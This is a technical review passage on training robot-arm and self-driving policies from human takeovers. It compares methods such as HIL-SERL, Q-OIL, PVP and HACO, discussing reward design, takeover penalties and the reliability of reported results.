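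$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)]-c\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A second network learns π̂, the person's expectation of what the robot will do. At every step, training compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether the person took over. Training also includes imitating the person's actions during takeovers.

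Suppose a car can only brake or hold its lane, the person expects it to hold its lane, c = 1, and the person doesn't take over. The table shows how well three policies explain the lack of a takeover.

| Policy's probability of braking | Predicted probability of a takeover | Loss if nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Silence is strong evidence against a policy that clearly favours braking, but it hardly distinguishes indifference from a preference for holding the lane. The person may also have stayed silent because they expected the car to brake by itself. Because both networks learn at the same time, training may adjust the expectation when it should adjust the policy.

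In four simulated tasks, MILE trained on 15 attempts and did at least as well as every competing method. However, the simulated supervisor favoured MILE, as noted earlier, and the competing methods lacked the demonstrations they normally start from. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave them demonstrations on a drawer-opening task, the copying methods became competitive. In the real-arm test, which involved one person and only the octagonal-block task, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while HG-DAgger and the other copying methods barely improved.

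### Improving large driving networks

Recent work applies takeovers to large networks that already drive from camera images. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called TakeVLA, both used takeovers by PDM-Lite, a scripted expert that reads the true positions of all road users from the CARLA simulator. *Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers by people with a keyboard, also in CARLA, for a system called HiL-OBC.

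All three report a driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for violations. Bench2Drive has 220 test routes covering 44 types of difficult situation. LangAuto tests cars that follow spoken-style directions. Its figures here are for the long routes.

| System | Who took over | Benchmark | Driving score | Routes completed on time without violations |
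|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Scripted expert | Bench2Drive | 61.8 → 71.4 | 25% → 41% |
| TakeVLA | Scripted expert | Bench2Drive | 84.8 → 89.7 | 65% → 74% |
| HiL-OBC | People | LangAuto | 27.0 → 35.6 | – |

TakeAD trains a driving network on preferences drawn from expert takeovers. The expert takes over for two seconds when it foresees a collision or when its steering differs from the network's by more than a set amount. The network first learns to copy the expert's actions, then trains on pairs in which the expert's action is preferred to the network's most probable one. Pairs in which the two actions agree add no loss. After one round, copying alone raised the success rate from 25.4 to 29.8 per cent, preferences alone to 33.2, and both together to 34.9. Liu and colleagues explain that copying makes good actions more likely without suppressing bad ones.

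Progress stopped after four rounds. The paper attributes this to the underlying network, which detects traffic lights but doesn't recognise their colour. The network also tends to keep the car still after it stops, so TakeAD still needs a hand-written rule that presses the accelerator if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with nothing in front of it. Before any learning from takeovers, this rule alone had raised the driving score by 5.5 points, more than the 4.0 points gained from the first round of training.

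Gao and colleagues object that training on preferences only fits the actions the expert has shown and never looks for better ones. TakeVLA's network writes a short explanation before it chooses a path, so they can train it on the last second before a takeover. They have no expert action for that second, so they train only the explanation, for example to warn that the car must stop. The network then tries out responses in two-second simulations of the recorded scenes. This step brings back a small hand-written reward, which is minus the distance from the expert's path, minus 30 for each step in which the car overlaps another road user.

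Adding takeover data accounts for most of TakeVLA's first-round gain in success rate, from 64.8 to 68.5 per cent. The remaining parts together added only 0.3 points, less than one route in 220. They did increase the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 7.6 to 8.2 seconds. Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because the expert has information that the network's single front camera can't capture.

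HiL-OBC copies corrections rather than comparing actions. A small network learns to predict the person's action and the probability of a takeover. The car blends the predicted action with the original policy's action, giving the prediction more weight when a takeover is more likely. Blending can be risky at an obstacle because averaging a left swerve and a right swerve steers the car straight ahead.

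Shi and colleagues tested HiL-OBC with three existing policies, and the table gives the result for the best of them, LMDrive. They claim fewer traffic violations, but on the long routes the infraction score got worse for all three policies, falling from 0.72 to 0.65 for LMDrive. This may be partly because the cars drove further and had more chances to break a rule. On shorter routes the score improved. Experienced drivers produced only slightly better policies than inexperienced ones, with driving scores of 35.6 and 34.5. When human data was limited to 1,500 frames, LMDrive did slightly worse than before. The researchers caution that sensor noise, communication delays and unpredictable people could cause problems outside the simulator.

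### Takeovers from cars on the road

Real cars can learn from takeovers too. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that started with a nearly random policy under human supervision and completed its route without help after about 80,000 steps. Cars already in use produce far more takeovers, but Liu and colleagues point out that academic researchers have had no public data set of these takeovers.

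*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used such records from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with ordinary drivers or safety testers at the wheel. One corresponding author lists an address at Changan, a Chinese carmaker. Each vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and after every takeover, and 11,162 of these segments were good enough to use. About 36 per cent of the original takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacles.

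These records are hard to turn into pairs of preferred and rejected paths. The network plans six seconds ahead, so the path recorded from three seconds before a takeover contains three seconds of the system's driving followed by three of the driver's. Treating the whole path as preferred rewards the system's mistake along with the driver's correction. The network's alternative plan is also a poor example of what to reject, because the car never carried out most of it.

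Ren and colleagues therefore use unpaired preferences. They train a scoring network to rate the recorded path before a takeover below the average of other possible paths, without specifying which alternative is best. The alternatives include the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, the network's own plans, and random variations of those plans. When an alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new example to copy. This happened in about a third of the moments just before takeovers.

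The retrained network passed 81.6 per cent of 587 test scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers, compared with 70.9 per cent for the network already in the cars and 75.3 per cent for one that copied the recorded driving. In a separate comparison of scorers, the success rate was 76.3 per cent with paired preferences modelled on TakeAD's, 77.2 per cent with no preferences and 81.4 per cent with unpaired preferences. Pairs that work with a scripted expert that reacts promptly may therefore be much less useful with real drivers.

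The 37-scene margin over plain copying probably overstates the method's advantage. Ren and colleagues compared several settings on the same scenes, and some of the other settings scored between 73 and 79 per cent. Surrounding traffic followed its recorded path whatever the car did. The checks Ren and colleagues describe cover collisions and valid output, so a car might still pass after missing its turn, the most common type of complaint.

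This developer-linked work shows that takeovers from production cars can improve a driving network in reconstructed scenes. Ren and colleagues also claim a practical path to updates that a manufacturer could send to cars already on the road, but they did not test the retrained network on a road. They cite improvements reported in road tests by World Engine, another project that uses fleet records. But World Engine uses the records mainly to generate dangerous situations for further training, so those improvements are not evidence that drivers' corrections themselves make good training data.

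## Adding a success signal or an inferred reward

The supervisor's behaviour is the only standard for a policy that learns only from takeovers, and that standard can be low, as the poor corrections recorded by Teegavarapu and colleagues showed. Copying corrections gives the policy no signal for doing better than the person who made them. A policy trained to avoid takeovers gets no further signal once the person stops intervening, even if it is still slow.

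A success signal gives the policy a standard that is independent of the human's demonstrations and corrections. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the start, and success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. The policy therefore gets a higher return by finishing faster, even if no one has shown it how. This is the best argument for keeping some reward, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments with robot arms.

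### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines a success detector, demonstrations and takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first steers the arm through the task for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A network learns to tell the two apart using camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the policy controls the arm, the detector gives a reward when the task is complete, and the operator takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.

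The learning algorithm is RLPD, which RLIF also used. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from a record of everything the arm did. The corrections provide experience that reaches the reward more often than trial and error would, but the policy isn't trained to copy them. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and not to keep finishing the task themselves, because long takeovers that end in success make the value function's estimates too high.

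The detectors were generally more than 95 per cent accurate, but even a low error rate matters when each attempt contains many images. If a detector wrongly reported success in 5 per cent of images, independently, an attempt of 50 images would produce at least one false success 92 per cent of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a policy that learns by trial and error will reach the situations where they occur. The team collected extra examples where the detector made mistakes.

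HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 out of 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks. On ten of them, it was compared with HG-DAgger, which was given the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows five of those ten tasks.

| Task | Training | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
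| Plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 → 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |

A task with 100 successes in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The remaining two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, were unsuited to takeovers, so their results provide little evidence about learning from corrections.

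In a more direct test of what takeovers contributed, Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell from 100 to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100 per cent on the pan task. Trained on the success signal alone, without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks, so it never received a reward it could learn from.

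### HIL-SERL in later comparisons

Later teams have had less success with HIL-SERL. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) and *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each compare it with a method of their own on five real tasks. The copying method in the table is ACT trained on 100 demonstrations without takeovers for *Res-HIL*, and HG-DAgger for *ReF-HIL*.

| Tested by | Task | Copying | HIL-SERL | New method |
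|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Peg in hole, easy | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| | Peg in hole, hard | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| | Inserting a vent lid | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| | Routing a cable, two cameras | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| | Routing a cable, three cameras | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Pushing a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% | 100% |
| | Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 100% |
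| | Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 95% |
| | Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| | Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 95% |

HIL-SERL did worse than copying on seven of the ten tasks. Short training time is one likely reason. HIL-SERL trained for at least an hour in the original experiments, but Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 to 45 minutes, and ReF-HIL's own runs took about an hour. A learner whose reward comes late needs many attempts to work out which early actions matter, whereas copying is useful from the first demonstration. Another possible reason is that each team knew its own method best. HIL-SERL isn't always slow, though, as it reached 90 per cent on the easy peg within ten minutes.

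When HIL-SERL succeeded, its insertions took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 to 6.0 seconds for Res-HIL. This fits the argument that a success signal lets a policy work faster than its teacher.

The vent lid shows how a success signal can go wrong. One edge of the lid has to go in before the other, because forcing it may damage the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid through the opening every time, but in 16 per cent of attempts it pushed the lid straight through. If the success signal in training accepted any lid that had gone through, it was a hand-written reward that left out the order of the edges, and this shortcut earned the full reward.

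### Q-OIL's two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues keep the success signal in Q-OIL and add a bonus b for every step under human control. The bonus draws the policy towards what people did without assuming their actions were correct. But a robot can collect more of it by getting into trouble, which prompts a human to take over.

Suppose the bonus b is 0.1 per step, a takeover lasts 20 steps, and the first corrective action is worth 0.50 in task reward. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses add 1.82 at that first step, for a total of 2.32. If the policy has learned to repeat the corrections, an ordinary *critic*, the network that learns the value function, then assigns 0.99 × 2.32 = 2.30 to the mistake that caused the takeover. It therefore rates the mistake well above an action worth 0.80 that would have avoided the trouble. Peng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried a reward of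 +1 for human actions.

Q-OIL therefore trains two critics, with the targets

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{task}}&=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\bigr],\\
y_{\text{opt}}&=r+b\,I+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Here r is the task reward and I is 1 if a person was in control. The optimistic critic Q_opt includes the bonus for the current step but estimates the value of later steps with the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The policy chooses actions with a high Q_opt.

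| Action | Value with one critic | Value of Q_opt with two critics |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake that caused the takeover | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| The first corrective action | 2.32 | 0.60 |
| An action that avoids the trouble | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With two critics, the correction gets a small advantage in the state where the person made it, and the mistake gets none. The separation is imperfect because a neural network also raises its estimates for similar situations.

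In a toy problem on a 20 × 20 grid, the single critic's values rose in every state the learner visited, and the learner got stuck. With two critics, it reached the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because corrections make up a shrinking share of the replayed data as takeovers become rare. But it fades slowly. If people controlled 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps, another 10,000 steps without help would only halve their share, from 20 to 10 per cent. The policy also has a copying term with a fixed weight of about 0.1, which doesn't fade.

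On three real tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), the paper reports success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised all the runs. The most informative comparison is with BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Both methods improved a large pretrained model that controls two arms. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, and BC+RL never did. People controlled the arms for 18 per cent of the steps with Q-OIL and 25 per cent with BC+RL. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and BC+RL in three, a difference that could be due to chance. People controlled the arms for 11 per cent of the steps with Q-OIL on that task and 24 per cent with BC+RL.

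### Res-HIL, GAINS and ReF-HIL

Res-HIL freezes a policy that has learned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second network to adjust its actions. The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot begins with the frozen policy's skill. Iavorskaia and colleagues reward success with 10 and penalise failure with −2. They also penalise the three steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, from the latest to the earliest, since the earlier steps are less likely to have caused it. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, which limits the total penalty for takeovers to about 0.2. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100 per cent success in eight minutes, while the version without this penalty was at 92 per cent after 30. That is a surprisingly large effect for such small penalties, and the team tested it on no other task. Removing the copying term instead left success at 20 per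 cent. At seven steps a second, the three penalised steps cover only 0.43 seconds. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react, and with that delay all three penalties would fall on steps after the mistake.

GAINS, by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for supervisors who vary in when they take over. It gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Its critics estimate the full distribution of possible returns from an action instead of only the average. Suppose one action always returns 6, and another returns 10 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, depending on whether the supervisor loses patience. The second has the higher average, 6.7. During training, GAINS compares candidate actions by the average of the lowest 70 per cent of outcomes, which is 6 for the first and 5.3 for the second, so it picks the first. On a simulated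 task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94 per cent success. When actions were drawn without this risk-averse comparison, success fell by 13 points and there were 28 more safety violations. A change to the loss that helps the large success reward spread had a bigger effect, 31 points, but it doesn't address inconsistent supervision. GAINS clearly led on two of the four simulated tasks, but the program that supplied the corrections on those two had itself been trained with GAINS, which seriously weakens the evidence. The real-world tests provide cleaner evidence. On picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes and finished the tasks faster than the human demonstrations.

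In ReF-HIL, Luo, Wang and colleagues use human data to set a lower bound on estimated values and to discourage actions far from those people have taken. A separate critic learns mainly from successful human experience, and the main critic is penalised if it gives the reference action, the one suggested by this data, a lower value than the separate critic does. This gives early steps a sensible value before the robot has ever succeeded alone. The policy is free to maximise estimated value within a region close to human actions, but outside that region the estimated value falls with distance from the reference action. ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success within 18 to 63 minutes on all five tasks. Without the lower bound, success on the two-branch cable task fell from 95 to 47 per cent. When the team added a penalty for not copying inside the region, the policy reached only 45 per cent after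 70 minutes, against 90 without the penalty. This is direct evidence that copying can limit a policy's performance, although each version had only one training run. Restricting actions to the region can also limit performance. On the gear task, removing the restriction raised success from 95 to 100 per cent and roughly halved the time taken.

### Does a takeover penalty change the best policy?

RLIF and RIFT penalise takeovers because they have no other reward. When a task reward exists, a takeover penalty could distort it. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Wu, Huang and colleagues claim that the penalty does not change which policy is best, assuming that people intervene only when the system behaves badly.

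A short argument shows how much depends on that assumption. Let J(π) be a policy's expected task reward, N(π) its expected number of takeovers and p the penalty for each. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)-p\,N(\pi).$$

If the supervisor never interrupts the best policy π\*, it keeps its full score J(π\*). Every other policy scored no higher to begin with and can only lose by the penalty, so π\* remains the best for any p. If the supervisor sometimes interrupts π\*, another policy π′ overtakes it when

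$$p\,\bigl[N(\pi^*)-N(\pi')\bigr]>J(\pi^*)-J(\pi').$$

Suppose the best way to turn left across traffic is worth 9 and a more timid way is worth 8. A nervous supervisor interrupts the first in 30 per cent of attempts and never interrupts the second. If each interruption carries a penalty p, the timid policy scores higher once p exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Wu and colleagues set the penalty at 10, the same as for a collision.

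Other forms of reward shaping don't need an assumption about the supervisor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change which policies are best. Leaving a state cancels the reward added for entering it. Nothing cancels a takeover penalty, so it can change which policies are best.

Real supervisors probably break the assumption. Some of the people Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded seem to have corrected the robot towards their own strategy, and a supervisor who does that will interrupt even an excellent policy. The experiments by Wu and colleagues do not test the assumption, because the supervisor in every run was a trained model of a human driver with fixed rules for when to step in.

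Another problem with Wu and colleagues' algorithm is that it applies its penalty of 10 at the first step under human control, where the recorded action is the person's. The critic therefore learns a lower value for the correction, while the copying term pulls the policy towards it, so the two parts of the algorithm partly work against each other. Q-OIL gives the correction a bonus instead, and RLIF avoids the problem by penalising the policy's last action before the takeover.

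The size of the penalty is hard to interpret without the rest of the reward. In the left-turn task, the car also loses one point per step for every metre per second that its speed differs from the target of 5 m/s. If the team used the formula as printed, a car that stands still loses 5 points per step. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a car that waits for a fifth of a second loses as many points as it would for a takeover or a collision.

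Wu and colleagues' main contribution is a way to choose which corrections to replay. A correction gets extra priority equal to

$$\exp\bigl[Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr],$$

where a_h is the person's action and π(s) is the policy's current choice. If the critic rates the person's action 1 higher, the extra priority is 2.72, and if it rates it 1 lower, 0.37. Poor corrections thus lose influence as the policy improves. This is possible only because the critic learns from a task reward and can disagree with the person.

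### Inferring the reward from corrections

Engineers can have the robot work out which reward would explain a correction instead of writing the reward themselves. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, did this with a robot arm that people could push. An arm normally treats a push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path, so if someone pushes it down because it is carrying a cup too high, it rises again as soon as they let go.

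Their arm scores a path ξ as θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists features such as height above the table and θ gives each a weight. A push bends the planned path ξ_R into a corrected path ξ_H, and the arm updates its weights by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\bigl[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\bigr].$$

If the push lowers the average height from 0.5 to 0.3 metres and α is 1, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The arm then replans and stays lower for the rest of the task, including in places where nobody pushed it. In a user study, this led to better performance with less human effort. A push can also tilt the cup by accident, and the arm would treat the tilt as a preference too. In a 2018 follow-up paper, members of the same team had the arm update only one feature per correction.

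Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one formula. They treat a correction, a demonstration or an emergency stop as a choice c from a set of options C, and assume that

$$P(c\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}.$$

Here r_θ(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, if θ describes what the person wants. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For an emergency stop, the options are to let the robot continue or to halt it.

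Suppose an arm is moving an object towards two bins and gives a probability of 0.3 to the left bin and 0.7 to the right. The person can push the arm left, push it right or leave it alone. If the left bin is the goal, these options are worth 1, −1 and 0. If the right bin is the goal, the first two values swap. The person pushes left. With β = 1, the formula gives this push a probability of 0.665 if the goal is the left bin and 0.090 if it is the right. Bayes' rule then gives

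$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{push left})=\frac{0.3\times0.665}{0.3\times0.665+0.7\times0.090}=0.76.$$

One push has reversed the arm's belief about which goal is more likely. With β = 0.2, which models a much clumsier person, the same push raises the probability only to 0.39. If the person doesn't push, the probability stays at 0.3, since doing nothing is equally likely under both goals. The calculation goes wrong if the person was pushing the arm away from a glass, because it considers only the two goals and still raises the probability of the left bin.

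*MEReQ* (2024) applies reward inference to a policy that already works. Learning a complete reward from corrections would take a lot of data, so MEReQ infers only a *residual reward*, the difference between what the existing policy seems to optimise and what the person wants. It then adjusts the policy with Residual Q-Learning, the same update RIFT uses. If a car drives well but too close to parked vehicles, MEReQ only has to infer the person's preference about distance. RIFT would learn that certain actions lead to a stop, without representing why.

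### Choosing what to add

A success signal is worth adding when a sensor can check the result, failed attempts do little harm, and the robot can practice for an hour or more. Plug insertion usually meets these conditions, but driving among other people does not. If the way the robot does the job also matters, the detector has to check that too, as the vent lid example showed. When practice time is short, starting from a policy that already succeeds fairly often, as Res-HIL does, or copying a skilled supervisor is better.

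A takeover penalty needs more care when there is already a task reward, because it can punish behaviour that would have succeeded. Engineers can estimate this risk by replaying a sample of takeovers in simulation and letting the policy continue. If the policy often succeeds, the supervisor is interrupting good behaviour, and the penalty should be small or absent. A bonus for corrections needs Q-OIL's separation of critics or some other way to avoid rewarding the mistake that led to the correction.

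Inferring a reward makes sense when a preference, such as keeping a cup low over any table, has to apply in places where nobody has corrected the robot, and when engineers can list the features the preference might depend on. If the list omits the real reason for a correction, the robot will learn the wrong preference and apply it in new places too.

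## Measuring human effort, crashes and final performance

In the main PVP experiment, people drove with a keyboard for 14,600 steps, or 24 minutes at ten steps a second. But they had to watch the car for all 40,000 steps, or about 67 minutes. Counting only the time at the controls understates the supervisor's time by a factor of almost three.

### What to measure

The number of steps under human control measures how much a person had to demonstrate. The total number of steps measures how much experience the algorithm needed, whoever was driving. Supervision time covers every step someone had to watch and should also include preparation. Peng and colleagues had participants complete at least ten successful practice drives before the main experiments, and none of the step counts include that practice.

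Crashes during training show how dangerous the learning process would be on a road. MetaDrive counts one crash for each time step in which the car touches a vehicle, an obstacle or the pavement, so half a second of scraping along something can count as five crashes.

The remaining measures describe the finished policy when it drives alone on routes it did not train on. *Success rate* is the share of drives that reach the destination, and *route completion* is the average share of the route that the car covers. A collision does not end a drive in these tests, so neither measure shows whether the car hit anything, and crashes per test drive must be measured separately.

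Training with fewer crashes can still produce a policy that crashes more in testing. PVP had 12 crashes in training with a steering wheel and about 77 with a keyboard, but the finished policy crashed 1.54 times per test drive after wheel training and 0.90 times after keyboard training. A wheel probably makes it easier to rescue the car, which keeps training safe, but the test result depends on what the network learned. The wheel result appears to come from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

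### Why a falling takeover rate can mislead

If people take over less and less often, the policy may be improving, or the supervisor may have become tired or come to trust the car too much. An example with invented numbers shows how these cases can look alike.

| Per 1,000 steps | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that call for a takeover | 20 | 15 |
| Share that the supervisor catches | 95% | 60% |
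| Takeovers | 19 | 9 |
| Mistakes that nobody corrects | 1 | 6 |

Takeovers fall by half, but the policy makes only a quarter fewer mistakes, and uncorrected mistakes rise sixfold. An algorithm that treats a lack of intervention as approval learns from these uncorrected mistakes as if they were good driving.

Li and colleagues warn that an exhausted supervisor may give late or incorrect feedback, but they still read HACO's falling takeover rate as a sign of growing autonomy. They support this by testing the network without a supervisor, which is the best check where it is safe. Cai and colleagues go a little further by plotting the takeover rate, the crashes in training and the success rate without a supervisor over the same 20,000 steps. If takeovers fall while crashes under supervision rise, the supervisor is probably missing dangers.

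An experimenter can't test a half-trained car unsupervised on a real road, but could show recordings of the session to a rested supervisor and count how often that person would have stepped in. In a simulator, the experimenter could also insert a known number of faults and count how many the supervisor catches.

### PVP against other methods in MetaDrive

Peng and colleagues compared PVP with several types of method. SAC, PPO and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise a hand-written reward. The safe-learning methods are also designed to keep crashes below a limit. SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag adjust the weight of a crash penalty during training, and CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) restricts each policy update. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy in the simulator until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrations.

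| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% ± 18 |
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 69% ± 8 |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% ± 9 |
| SAC-Lag | – | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% ± 29 |
| PPO-Lag | – | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 51% ± 17 |
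| CPO | – | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 1.71 | 21% ± 29 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | – | 2.17 | 7% ± 2 |
| GAIL | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 25,900 | 1.31 | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% ± 4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between training runs. PVP reached about the same success rate as SAC with 1/25 of the steps and about 1/36 of the crashes. This is a large practical advantage on a real car, where a million steps would mean 28 hours of driving and thousands of collisions. It matters less in a simulator, since SAC needs no human attention once an engineer has written the reward.

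The table doesn't show that PVP drives better than SAC. Their success rates differ by four percentage points, while SAC's varies by 18 points across its runs. PVP's policy also crashed slightly more often per test drive than SAC's, and almost twice as often as TD3's.

PVP had few crashes in training mostly because its run was short. Its rate was 1.9 crashes per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for SAC, 1.8 for SAC-Lag and 1.7 for TD3. HACO's rate of 3.3 was worse than SAC's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the supervised methods, because the other learners' averages include hundreds of thousands of steps of fairly competent driving late in training. Even so, PVP crashed 77 times in 67 minutes, or once every 52 seconds, with a person watching throughout. The people who recorded the demonstrations crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000, so driving with a keyboard was part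 of the problem.

The human effort reported for HG-DAgger and IWR also needs a correction. In the HACO paper, both methods first trained on 30,000 steps of demonstrations, and their totals in the PVP paper seem to include those steps. If so, IWR needed only about 5,800 steps of human control during live training, fewer than PVP. PVP would then save effort over IWR only if the demonstrations still had to be collected. A company with a large archive of recorded driving might reasonably count the demonstrations as no extra effort.

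### Results in CARLA

In CARLA the network drove from a simplified image of the road seen from above, and the person used a steering wheel.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Route completion | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 24% | 0% |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 11% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 5,000 | – | 42% | 20% ± 10 |
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 24,000 | 64% | 47% |
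| IWR | 5,700 | 24,000 | 69% | 60% |
| HACO | 4,800 | 24,000 | 52% | 40% |
| PVP | 6,600 | 24,000 | 92% | 73% ± 8 |

PVP used more human steps here than IWR or HACO, so its advantage was better results rather than less human effort. Peng and colleagues trained and tested in the same simulated town, with random start points and route lengths. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar roads.

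The paper doesn't state the number of test drives in CARLA, but it was probably small. The success rates for single runs, including those of PVP's altered versions, are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which would fit 15 drives per test. If so, PVP's lead over IWR is two drives.

Li and colleagues had earlier run HACO on a harder CARLA test, training it in one town and testing it in another. HACO succeeded in 35 per cent of drives after 8,000 steps, and PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate. HACO had about 12 safety violations per test drive and PPO about 81. Learning from takeovers again needed far less experience, but HACO still failed about two drives in three, far too many for it to be useful.

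Peng and colleagues also trained a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. PVP solved the task in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance. The separate test set held only one scene.

### How firm the comparison is

The reinforcement learning baselines had five training runs each. The human-supervised methods had fewer because people's time was limited. HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO have no reported spread, so their scores in the MetaDrive table probably come from one run each. One unlucky session, such as one with a distracted supervisor, could explain much of a poor score.

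Three runs still leave wide uncertainty. HACO's own paper reports 83 per cent from three runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The usual 95 per cent interval for the average is then

$$83\pm4.30\times\frac{4}{\sqrt3}\approx 83\pm10,$$

or 73 to 93 per cent. The factor of 4.30 is large because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. For SAC, with five runs and a standard deviation of 18, the interval stretches from 60 per cent to the maximum.

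Reporting the best saved version of each policy, as Peng and colleagues did, inflates scores. Suppose ten saved versions all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each gets 50 test drives. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 88 per cent on average. The researchers did this in every experiment, so it doesn't obviously favour PVP, but it raises scores most where results vary widely or there are many versions to choose from. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of drives would remove this bias.

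The participants also knew how the simulator scores a drive, so the test measures how well PVP learns the aims of a supervisor who has been briefed on the scoring. A driver who had not been briefed might make corrections for the sake of comfort or courtesy, and the resulting policy might score lower but please passengers more.

The HACO and PVP papers also report the same success rates and crash counts for SAC, PPO and the safe-learning methods. Both papers therefore rely on one set of runs for these baselines, so their comparisons with SAC are not fully independent.

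### Why HACO scored 83 per cent and then 14

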